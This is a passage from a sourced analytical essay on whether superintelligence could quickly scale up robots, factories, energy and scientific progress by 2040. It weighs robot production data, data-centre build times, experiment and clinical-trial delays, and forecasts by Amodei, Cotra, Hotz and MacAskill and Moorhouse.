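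The government tables also record averages, while growth depends on what the next factory needs. A new factory might need less capital than the average existing one because its equipment is more efficient, or more if it can't share the roads, ports and suppliers that grew up around older plants. The equipment tables cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 sectors is assigned the figure for its broad industry. These averages can easily hide a product that is slow and expensive to make. When a critic suggested that chips would limit the whole economy's growth, djbinder answered that they make up too little of the total capital, but acknowledged that he might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

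The calculation omits land because no industry produces it. Physically, land would hardly limit growth at first. Binder's solar film would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, so an area the size of Sweden could supply all the energy people use today, about 18 terawatts. A sixteenfold increase would need about 5% of the world's land, nearly the area of Australia, and owners and neighbours would probably object. Covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings of today's use. If energy use doubled every year from 2026 to 2040, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So the physical economy might double yearly for part of that period, but not for all of it on solar power from Earth.

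At the maximum growth rate, factories sell mostly to other factories, so sales do not depend on wages at first. This partly answers another common objection, that nobody could buy the output if machines took everyone's job. Trammell and Korinek also find that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are. But investors build factories because they expect someone to want the final product. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is plenty of need, but people without wages would require dividends, benefits or some other income to buy that output. Governments that wanted weapons could keep buying them even if people had no such income.

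Critics fairly complain that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says little about how likely it is. He calculates a maximum growth rate, and people may choose to grow more slowly. His calculation also doesn't justify treating a forecast of slow growth as a hidden prediction that full automation won't happen. Someone could expect full automation and still forecast slow growth because they think owners will consume most of the output or voters will refuse to let the land be used.

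If automation is complete in 2030 but people go on consuming four-fifths of GDP, as Americans do now, the one-good economy would grow at 0.2/1.2 − 0.08, or about 9% a year. That is close to China's pace in the 2000s, and it would make the economy about 2.4 times as large by 2040. Binder's 71-sector version grows somewhat faster, with energy output doubling in just under six years, ignoring construction lags. Either result would be exceptionally fast for a rich country, but energy use per person in 2040 would still fall short of the fivefold cut-off.

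## How quickly could robots, factories and power supply grow from today's base?

Binder's doubling times apply only once machines can do all the work, and the world has very few such machines today. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, or one for every 200,000 or so people with a job. The start-up delay is the time from the arrival of superintelligence until physical production grows at its full automated speed. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the start of 2030 and output doubles every year after the delay. Output could then grow 256-fold by 2040 if the delay lasts two years, but only fourfold if it lasts eight.

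### Robot production today

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) measure how fast production is growing now and how fast it grew in past emergencies, then work out which factories or parts would run short. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so a superintelligence with capable robots could presumably expand production faster than they estimate.

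| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The unweighted average of the five doubling times is about three years, but the slow growth of robotic arms pulls it up, so it is a poor guide to humanoids. The six-month doubling time for humanoids isn't reliable either, because a tiny number is easy to double and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the ten-month figure for quadrupeds, which customers use for inspection and security. Some of their projections for 2031 don't match their own doubling times. If the annual number of drones doubled every 33 months, it would reach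 about 73 million, but the report gives 312 million.

The choice of doubling time makes an enormous difference by 2040. Ten million humanoids a year is 625 times the output of 2025, which takes log₂(625), or 9.3, doublings. One billion a year takes 15.9. Counting from the middle of 2025, production would reach those levels in these years:

| Doubling time | 10 million a year | 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
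| 3 years | 2053 | 2073 |
| 1 year | 2034 | 2041 |
| 6 months | 2030 | 2033 |

The supply of raw materials would not prevent the world from making a billion robots a year. Tesla's Optimus weighs 125 pounds, according to Jacobs in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*. A billion such robots would weigh about 57 million tonnes, less than half the weight of the cars and lorries made worldwide each year.

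So far in 2026, humanoid robot shipments have grown at close to the rate in the fastest row. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and forecasts over 50,000 for the full year, which implies a doubling in about seven months. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the first half, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The firm expects about 60,000 for the year but only half a million by 2030, which implies that the doubling time will lengthen to around 16 months. IDC (2026), another market research firm, has almost the same forecast for 2030.

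### What the robots can do

The number of robots matters only if they can do the work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviews 14 tasks and grades each from early research to commercial use. It covers only robots that act without human control, which excludes most of the machines in today's factories.

| Task | Best evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable, close to human speed | Commercial use |
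| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate for an hour, four times slower than a worker | Works in the laboratory |
| Folding laundry | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Works in the laboratory |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Robots have plugged cables only into ports that are easy to reach | Serious limits in the laboratory |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Early research |

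Robots do well where engineers can design the surroundings for them, as in a warehouse, or where small errors do no harm, as in driving across a room. They do badly where the work needs precision and the surroundings keep changing, as on a building site. This is a reason to doubt that robots will rebuild cities soon.

A robot can make up for being somewhat slower than a person by working longer hours, but not for being much slower. Rivière and Denain think slowness matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day, which is 140 hours a week, or three and a half times a normal working week. With those hours, a robot that is three times slower than a person can replace one full-time worker, but one that is ten times slower, the bottom of the range they report, does about a third of one job.

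Over 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, according to the Counterpoint figures in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, as ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports. Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The two firms may define their categories differently, since a robot that greets shoppers is arguably a commercial one.

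The American company Agility Robotics has the longest commercial record with humanoids and earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found only one deployment that a customer had confirmed with a count of work done. At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, Agility's robots have moved more than 100,000 plastic crates since 2024. Agility lists three robots there and says they are about 98% accurate while on task. Neither company has published how many crates a robot moves per hour or how often a person has to step in. GXO's chief executive says the robots haven't paid for themselves yet and expects them to need a couple more years, but GXO is extending the arrangement to two more warehouses.

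Some factory trials look better. Nexithon Technologies also reports that a robot from the company PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the time to make a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. But 2,283 successes in a row are consistent with an error rate of about one in 760. At that rate, a robot doing one task every 12.9 seconds around the clock could make nearly nine mistakes a day.

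This evidence describes the starting point, and a superintelligence could quickly change the software. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's language model Astra taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connected it to a robotic arm, although OpenAI had not designed it to work in the physical world. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. But robots also wear out. Wires in their joints break after enough bending, and the robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. Better software can't make an existing wire stronger, but a better engineer might design one that lasts longer.

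### If demand suddenly jumped

Denain and Rivière next suppose that robots become able to do most manual jobs, so that money is no longer a constraint. They compare this with how wars changed the production of aircraft, tanks, rubber, drones and shells. American fighter output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 during it, so the yearly growth factor rose 2.2-fold. For Soviet tanks it rose about 1.4-fold. Quadruped robot production now grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. They estimate that a similar shock would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1, so production would double every five to eight months.

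The humanoid scenario places the jump in growth at the end of 2027, when production has reached 200,000 a year. Three years later, production would be between 10 million and 30 million a year. The range depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. The growth factor for small attack drones rose only 1.2-fold after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while the factor for American synthetic rubber rose more than fourfold. Humanoid production is already growing fast, but so was American tank output, whose annual growth factor still rose from 2.57 before the shock to 4.47 after it.

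Production can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. Building one takes six to nine months at best in China, and usually 10 to 12, but two years or more in most Western countries. By this account, Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from ground-breaking to trial production, longer than the 168 days Binder cites. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

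Making ten million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 very large factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build them and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These numbers are small for a world that already makes about 90 million vehicles a year. Factory construction therefore delays the start of the expansion much more than it limits its eventual size.

### The gearboxes in a robot's joints

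The high-precision reducer is the robot part most likely to run short. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a gearbox between the motor and the joint that lowers the speed and raises the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs between 20 and 40 reducers.

The model robot in the Epoch report uses six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the output of 2025. If shipments reach 50,000 in 2026, that limit will be only ten times that number.

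The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids, when other machines need them too. More dexterous hands could also triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because they require tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and double again by 2030 even without a shock, and think a shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

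Allowing for both factories and reducers, they call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable after a shock in 2027. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. So the limit of 500,000 is a serious obstacle for 2028, but it gives little reason to expect low production in 2040.

80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a reason to expect demand to keep up. If costs fall by 20% with every doubling of production, as they did for solar panels, ten doublings would cut the price of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. Customers could save much less than that. A McKinsey partner whom Jacobs quotes says that of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots, only about $20 goes on the machine and most of the rest goes on protecting people from it. On those figures, cutting the robot's price by 90%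 would lower the total bill by 18%. Humanoids may need less protection around them because they are lighter than most industrial robots.

A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. If the prototype came in 2030, the world would have that many robots in 2040 at the earliest. The participant bases this estimate on comparisons such as Waymo's slow expansion, which a superintelligence might have sped up.

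### The data-centre boom

Data centres are the best current test of how fast people can build when money is plentiful. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It has grown faster than the buildings or their power supply because each new generation of chips does more computing with the same electricity.

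Epoch AI uses satellite pictures, permits and company statements to time the construction of the largest American data centers. It counts construction as starting when land clearing becomes visible, and normally counts a building as operational 150 days after it gets its roof, which is about how long it takes to install and connect the computers. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that it takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis.

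Epoch expected five AI data centres to reach a gigawatt between January and July 2026. In its September ranking, the largest one operating was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, so by that count all five were late. Epoch's power estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.5, though, and a 5% shortfall is well within that error. xAI had still built almost a gigawatt in about a year and a half.

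Across the whole industry, the gap between plans and results is wider. Developers of nearly 600 data center projects once said they would bring more than 30 gigawatts online in 2026, but SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* now forecasts about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts. SynMax sells construction forecasts, and some of the missing projects were probably never serious, so the 20-gigawatt gap overstates how much capacity physical shortages have held back.

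The shortages are real, though. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated in 2025 that buyers of large transformers were waiting about two and a half years. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, said late that year that it had nearly sold out through 2028. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips use, had found buyers for all its 2026 output by October 2025. Northern Virginia's utility warned in 2024 that the largest data centres could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Politics adds to the delays. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a pause on grid approvals in Texas and a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio.

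A company willing to pay enough has often found a way around such waits, as xAI did with its gas turbines in Memphis. But paying to get turbines sooner delays another buyer's delivery, and the total supply grows only when turbine makers expand. They have been slow to expand, partly because American orders collapsed after a boom around 2000 and left them with idle factories. An automated economy would need turbines, transformers and memory chips for everything at once, so the experience of the whole industry is a better guide to that economy's first few years than the experience of xAI.

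The boom also involves only one kind of building. Data centres are large sheds full of standard equipment, often on open land, and they reached this pace with spending of less than 2% of GDP. The same money and urgency would probably build solar farms and warehouses about as quickly, but the boom is weak evidence of how quickly a street where people live could be rebuilt.

### Which shortages could AI relieve?

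Better AI could help most quickly by reducing the need for scarce parts. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers, which suggests that good control software can partly replace complicated hands and the reducers inside them. More efficient AI models would need less memory for the same work. Engineers can also replace gas turbines with solar panels and batteries, which factories already make in huge numbers. A superintelligence could redesign thousands of sites to suit whatever equipment was available.

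Grid operators check new connections with simulations that AI could finish in hours. AI could also schedule a data centre's work around the few hours a year when the grid is full, so that fewer sites would need a new line. Developers who do need one would still have to get land, permits and transformers.

Shortages take longest to fix when they require a new factory full of specialised equipment. A memory-chip plant usually takes two years or more to build and longer to reach full output. If superintelligence arrived at the start of 2030 and companies ordered new plants that month, most of the extra memory would probably arrive in 2032 or later. Turbine makers would need skilled workers or machines to cast blades that survive extreme heat, and customers would want new suppliers' blades tested. A start-up delay of around three years therefore seems reasonable if capable robots arrive along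 with superintelligence and governments grant permits quickly. The delay would be considerably longer if engineers still had to develop the robots or if permits took their usual four or five years.

If humanoid robot production reached 10 million a year in 2033 and stayed at that level, companies would make about 70 million more robots by the start of 2040, or about one for every 50 people who work today. If production instead doubled every year after 2033, they would make about 1.3 billion.

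## Can greater intelligence shorten experiments, testing and design?

The three-year start-up delay allows time for building factories and testing their products. A superintelligence could design a turbine blade much faster than people can, but someone would still have to cast the blade, run it in a hot engine and see how long it lasted. Dario Amodei's well-known essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) tries to estimate how far better thinking could shorten such waits. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI, though he is more cautious about speed than some forecasters who have no such interest.

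### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to something is the benefit of having a little more of it while everything else stays the same. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He suggests asking how much greater intelligence would help with each task, and how soon.

Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies, which is close to superintelligence. He doubts that it would transform the world within days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little, a concern he says Cowen has raised without fully believing it. He lists five limits on what such an AI could do.

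| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more results from particle accelerators | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially | Very little |
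| Human constraints | Trial rules, habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, or run trials where there is less bureaucracy |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Complexity is difficult to overcome, even with much better measurements. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only ten days. Amodei expects most of the other limits to slow AI a great deal at first, but less as it finds ways around them.

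In biology, he estimates that such an AI would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. He argues that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck, and many could have been made years earlier. Most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

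His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, the gene-editing method. Biologists first saw the underlying bacterial DNA in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Lack of imagination explains only part of that delay, because even a genius in 1990 would have lacked the data. Researchers worked out in 2005 that the DNA was a defence against viruses by matching it to viral sequences in databases that had barely existed in the 1980s.

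Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. More researchers can run more experiments in parallel, but each line of work still needs some minimum number of successive attempts. For similar reasons, he expects AI that improves itself to speed up science less than people imagine. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his definition of powerful AI.

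If that point came in 2030, Amodei's century of biology would be complete between 2035 and 2040. Nearly all of it could come true without changing the tests for housing, vehicles or energy. Amodei writes that even with better mental health, the world might not look different from outside. Medicine is also an imperfect guide to engineering. Engineers can calculate a bridge's behavior far better than biologists can calculate a cell's, so AI might design bridges sooner than drugs. But Amodei points out that people generally use new drugs once they exist, whereas rules and fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.

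### Eight years of design and two years of waiting

Suppose a new machine takes ten years to develop. Engineers spend eight years on design and analysis and two years waiting for prototypes and test results. If AI makes the design work s times faster, the project takes:

8/s + 2 years

Design that is ten times faster cuts the project to 2.8 years, and design that is 100 times faster cuts it to just under 2.1. Even instant design leaves the two years of waiting, so the project can never go more than five times as fast. (This is the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5, where 80% of the work becomes free.)

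Extra engineers can't remove the waiting if each test depends on the result of the one before. Some individual tests are also slow. Builders usually judge the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. A study of whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes about three years, because mice live about that long. Reflex's robot wires, which must survive 20 million bends, would take 231 days to test at one bend a second.

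Engineers can speed up some of these tests. Ten bends a second would cut the wire test to 23 days, but faster bending heats the wire and may break it in a way that normal use would not. Solar panel makers can't wait 25 years to see whether a panel lasts that long, so they keep it at 85°C in very humid air for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Such tests are useful for materials whose failures engineers already understand, but much less reliable for new ones, because they can cause damage that would never occur outdoors and fail to reveal damage that would.

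The two years of waiting can shrink too, though. Suppose they consist of eight trials of three months each, one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Design | Waiting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 months | 24 months | – |
| AI designs 100 times faster | 1 month | 24 months | 4.8 times |
| Simulation replaces four of the eight trials | 1 month | 12 months | 9 times |
| Two of the remaining trials run at the same time | 1 month | 9 months | 12 times |
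| Each trial takes two months instead of three | 1 month | 6 months | 17 times |

So the fivefold limit holds only if the waiting time stays fixed. But if one of the remaining trials were a year-long endurance test that nobody could shorten, the project could not go even ten times as fast.

Simulation works best where people already have plenty of data. American weapons scientists have managed without nuclear test explosions since 1992, but they have the results of more than a thousand earlier tests and mostly maintain existing designs. The Boeing 777 was the first airliner designed entirely on computers, but its flight tests still took ten months. A superintelligence would write better simulations, but it would have to measure a new material before simulating it accurately.

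Engineers can run trials in parallel, even when each would normally depend on the last, by building every version in advance. Three options at each of four stages would require 81 prototypes, which cheap robots might well make affordable, but ten options at each of eight stages would require 100 million.

Choosing better experiments can save even more time. Suppose a machine fails and any one of 1,000 parts could be the cause. Replacing one part at a time could take 999 tests. If an engineer can replace half of the suspect parts at once, each test rules out half of them, and ten tests are enough. The engineer can even run all ten at the same time on ten copies of the machine, by numbering the parts in binary and using one test for each digit. But if every part were equally suspect, even a superintelligence could not reliably find the fault with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests. To use fewer,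 it would need prior knowledge or an instrument that revealed more than yes or no, which is one reason Amodei puts so much weight on new measuring tools.

### Clinical trials

Drug trials combine nearly all of these delays. Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows them, but thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. This fits the statistics, because weaker drugs need larger trials. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A drug with a d of 0.1 needs 1,600 people in each group, while one five times as strong needs 64.

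Covid vaccines show how fast a trial can go when a product works very well. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 43,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. By the final analysis, 170 had fallen ill with Covid, 162 of whom had received the placebo. Amodei notes that mRNA vaccines won approval in nine months and argues that two would have been enough. That would have been very tight, because the two doses were three weeks apart and the main count of cases began a week after the second, nearly halfway through the two months. More volunteers would have produced 170 cases sooner, but would not have shortened those four weeks or revealed side effects that take months to appear.

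Amodei allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works well. That leaves room for five to ten attempts in sequence over 5 to 10 years, with any number of other drugs developed in parallel. This is enough for his forecast if AI gets most drugs right within a few tries.

Treatments for ageing are harder to test quickly, because their effect on lifespan takes decades to appear. Amodei concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without anyone being able to tell by then. He hopes for biomarkers, measurements such as a blood test that would quickly show whether a treatment slows ageing. But biomarkers can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

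### Nanotechnology in a year or two

Cotra's forecast is much bolder than Amodei's. She expects superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build things, possibly including copies of themselves, by placing individual molecules.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes an intermediate stage in the early 2030s, when she expects AI to beat the best human experts at any job they could do remotely. The AI would use human labour to build robots, and perhaps within a year or two machines would run the whole chain from raw materials to computer chips. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. AI companies are keen to automate,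 and they could take over suppliers that were not.

That is a reasonable argument about how quickly one rich industry adopts working machines, but it is much weaker support for a date by which AI would invent machines that nobody knows how to build. Only eight three-month experiments fit into two years if they run in sequence, and no one knows whether nanotechnology needs eight or eight hundred. Cotra was more guarded in her Asterisk debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, where she said only that it was hard to push the probability of a nanotechnology route very low. Lee thought such a route might take decades to develop.

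Another forecast shows how much the timeline depends on time spent waiting. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI working 100 times as fast as people could develop nanotechnology and self-replicating probes in "five years or so", and that 500 years of ordinary progress would at least be enough for them. Dividing 500 by 100 gives five years only if all of the work speeds up. If a fifth of those 500 years were waiting that nobody could shorten, the work would take 104 years. The essay doesn't give that fraction, nobody has measured it, and much of the waiting could run in parallel, so 104 years is no better as a forecast.

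Epoch AI's staff want researchers to fill this gap one technology at a time. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. Researchers might assume that each copy of the AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single high-end chip. Damon Binder's solar design is the only public analysis of this kind that Epoch AI's staff can think of.

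They also answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They suggest first considering a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they probably couldn't, people can then debate which extra abilities would make the difference.

Their best evidence that such analysis can work is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains:

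v = u × ln(M/m)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the rocket's mass with fuel and m is its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about eight times as much as the empty one. With gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre a second, the ratio would be 12,000. Arthur C. Clarke was similarly early, by about 19 years, with his plan for three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator and relay signals around the world.

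Both men showed what was possible but not when it would happen. Clarke also expected his satellites to be crewed space stations. Epoch's staff admit that they selected these cases to make their point and that including failures might make the record look much worse. Nanotechnology itself is less encouraging. K. Eric Drexler published detailed designs for molecular factories in *Nanosystems* (1992), and nobody has built one, although few laboratories have seriously tried. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. Smarter AI could probably settle much of that dispute by calculation, but it would still have to make the first working parts.

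### Wrong parts and slow boats

George Hotz, whose company comma sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, thinks that people who expect a sudden take-off have never had to ship hardware. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he attacks AI Futures Project's scenario, which includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean. He asks whether anyone considered the barnacles, and writes that suppliers send the wrong part, or the part fails after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that melts the solder. He grants that people can manage all of this, but says that human speed usually isn't what limits them. For example, the cheap boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make with little human involvement.

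Hotz is right that these delays would survive superintelligence, at least at first. But a long delivery time slows revisions much more than it slows steady production. Boats that take three weeks to arrive can still deliver a load every day if enough of them are sailing, and a chip plant can finish thousands of chips a day even though each one takes three months. Delays add up when engineers have to see one version fail before they can order the next. Suppose a new robot controller needs five versions, each with three months for the chip, three weeks on the boat and a month of testing. That would take just under two years even if design took no time. Air freight would save about three months. This is strong evidence against a take-off within weeks, but there is plenty of time before 2040 for several such projects in a row.

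The wrong parts and warped chips are a different kind of problem, because experience helps with them. In the Asterisk debate, Lee argued that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replied that companies would profit from training AI on those jobs, and that a generally capable AI could study the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

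The second reply is the best answer to Hotz, since his own engineers presumably learned that way. AI could also share a lesson from one factory with every other factory the same day, which people can't do. But it would still have to wait for the machine to finish each attempt, so trial and error would go much faster in a workshop that makes a bracket in an hour than in a plant that makes a chip in three months.

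Cotra told 80,000 Hours why such exchanges rarely change anyone's mind. People who expect slow change have seen many exciting technologies come and go without raising economic growth, so they assume that any forecast of fast change has left out some obstacle. People who expect fast change look into each obstacle and conclude that it might reduce growth from an extreme peak, but not to 2% or even 10% a year. Hotz's examples fit both views, because the delays he describes are real but add up to months or a few years.

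### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most careful case that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Their argument begins with research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year for humans and, by their estimate, about 25-fold a year for AI. Once AI's contribution matches the human total, the combined effort should therefore grow much faster than it does now.

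Making progress ten times faster takes far more than ten times the research effort, because each advance makes the next one harder to find and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. If progress depended only on thinking, that would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

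They acknowledge that experiments and equipment also matter, so they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. But the allowance is a guess, and extra thinking may not be able to make up for slow experiments at all. In the ten-year project, making design ten million times faster instead of 100 times faster saves less than a month.

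MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest extremely carefully. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the right ones. Society would also have a strong reason to pay for more laboratories and staff them, first with people directed by AI and later with robots. The same methods raised the project's speed-up from 5 to 17, so they deserve serious consideration.

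They also reply that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. They argue that even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, the world could see a century's worth of development if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. That may be true, but it makes their conclusion less useful for judging what the world would look like. A hundred years of mathematics in a decade would not change how streets look unless someone also turned it into materials and machines.

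In their own history of the last century, replayed at ten times the speed, the first atomic bomb test comes around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Physicists might have managed the theory in that time. But the bomb also needed plutonium, and the first large reactor to make it, at Hanford in Washington State, took about 11 months to build. At ten times the speed, workers would have had to finish it in about a month.

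MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that, even with these obstacles, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. If they are right and the decade starts in 2030, the inventions would still be spread across it. A new kind of power plant that passed its last test in 2032 could be running in many countries by 2040, while one that passed in 2039 would probably still be under construction.

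## Could daily life stay familiar while output grows fast?

Many people might never see the new power plants. Iceland generates about 50 megawatt-hours of electricity per person each year, more than ten times as much as Britain, yet a street in Reykjavik looks much like one in any other Nordic town. Aluminium companies built smelters in Iceland because power was cheap, and the smelters use around two-thirds of the country's electricity. To supply the largest one, the national power company flooded 57 square kilometres of the eastern highlands, where very few people live.

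A country's output can therefore grow enormously without changing most people's surroundings. For that to happen on a much larger scale, the new industry would have to be built away from where people live, and people would have to choose not to rebuild their towns once they could afford to.

### Where the new factories would stand

Most factories are near towns because their workers have to commute. Robots don't, so the owner of an automated factory could choose a site for its sunlight, ore or harbour. Few people would object to a factory in the desert, and fewer still to one far out at sea, although salt water corrodes machinery and Hotz is right that barnacles are a problem there.

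In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments make this separation a legal requirement. The United States, China and their partners restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones that all of them can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the governments want to catch dangerous inventions and stop either power from outgrowing the other. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one within ten years. Alexander adds that the zones would keep any "200-story-tall nano-assembly plant" out of people's backyards.

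Products from factories in the zones would still reach towns. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads AI Futures Project, discussed the scenario in an 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. He described people living in apartment buildings that large numbers of robots had built within the last few years. Either those buildings are inside the zones, or robots also work outside them.

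The scenario also limits the number of robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes an American cap of 80 million in 2032, about one for every four people, with permits costing around $200,000 each. The reviewer thinks the price would be higher. Even at $200,000, a permit would cost nearly seven times as much as the robot body in Binder's calculations, so owners would probably send their robots to the most profitable work first, which might well be making chips rather than rebuilding suburbs.

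### Land for ten times the electricity

Solar power needs more land than most other kinds of industry, so it is a good test of whether growth could stay out of sight. Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, used satellite pictures to measure more than 90% of the large solar farms that American developers had built by 2019. Farms whose panels turn to follow the sun typically generate 394 megawatt-hours a year per acre. That is 97 gigawatt-hours per square kilometre, or an average of 11 watts per square metre. The land needed for ten times today's electricity is then:

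land = 10 × electricity generated per year / output per square kilometre per year

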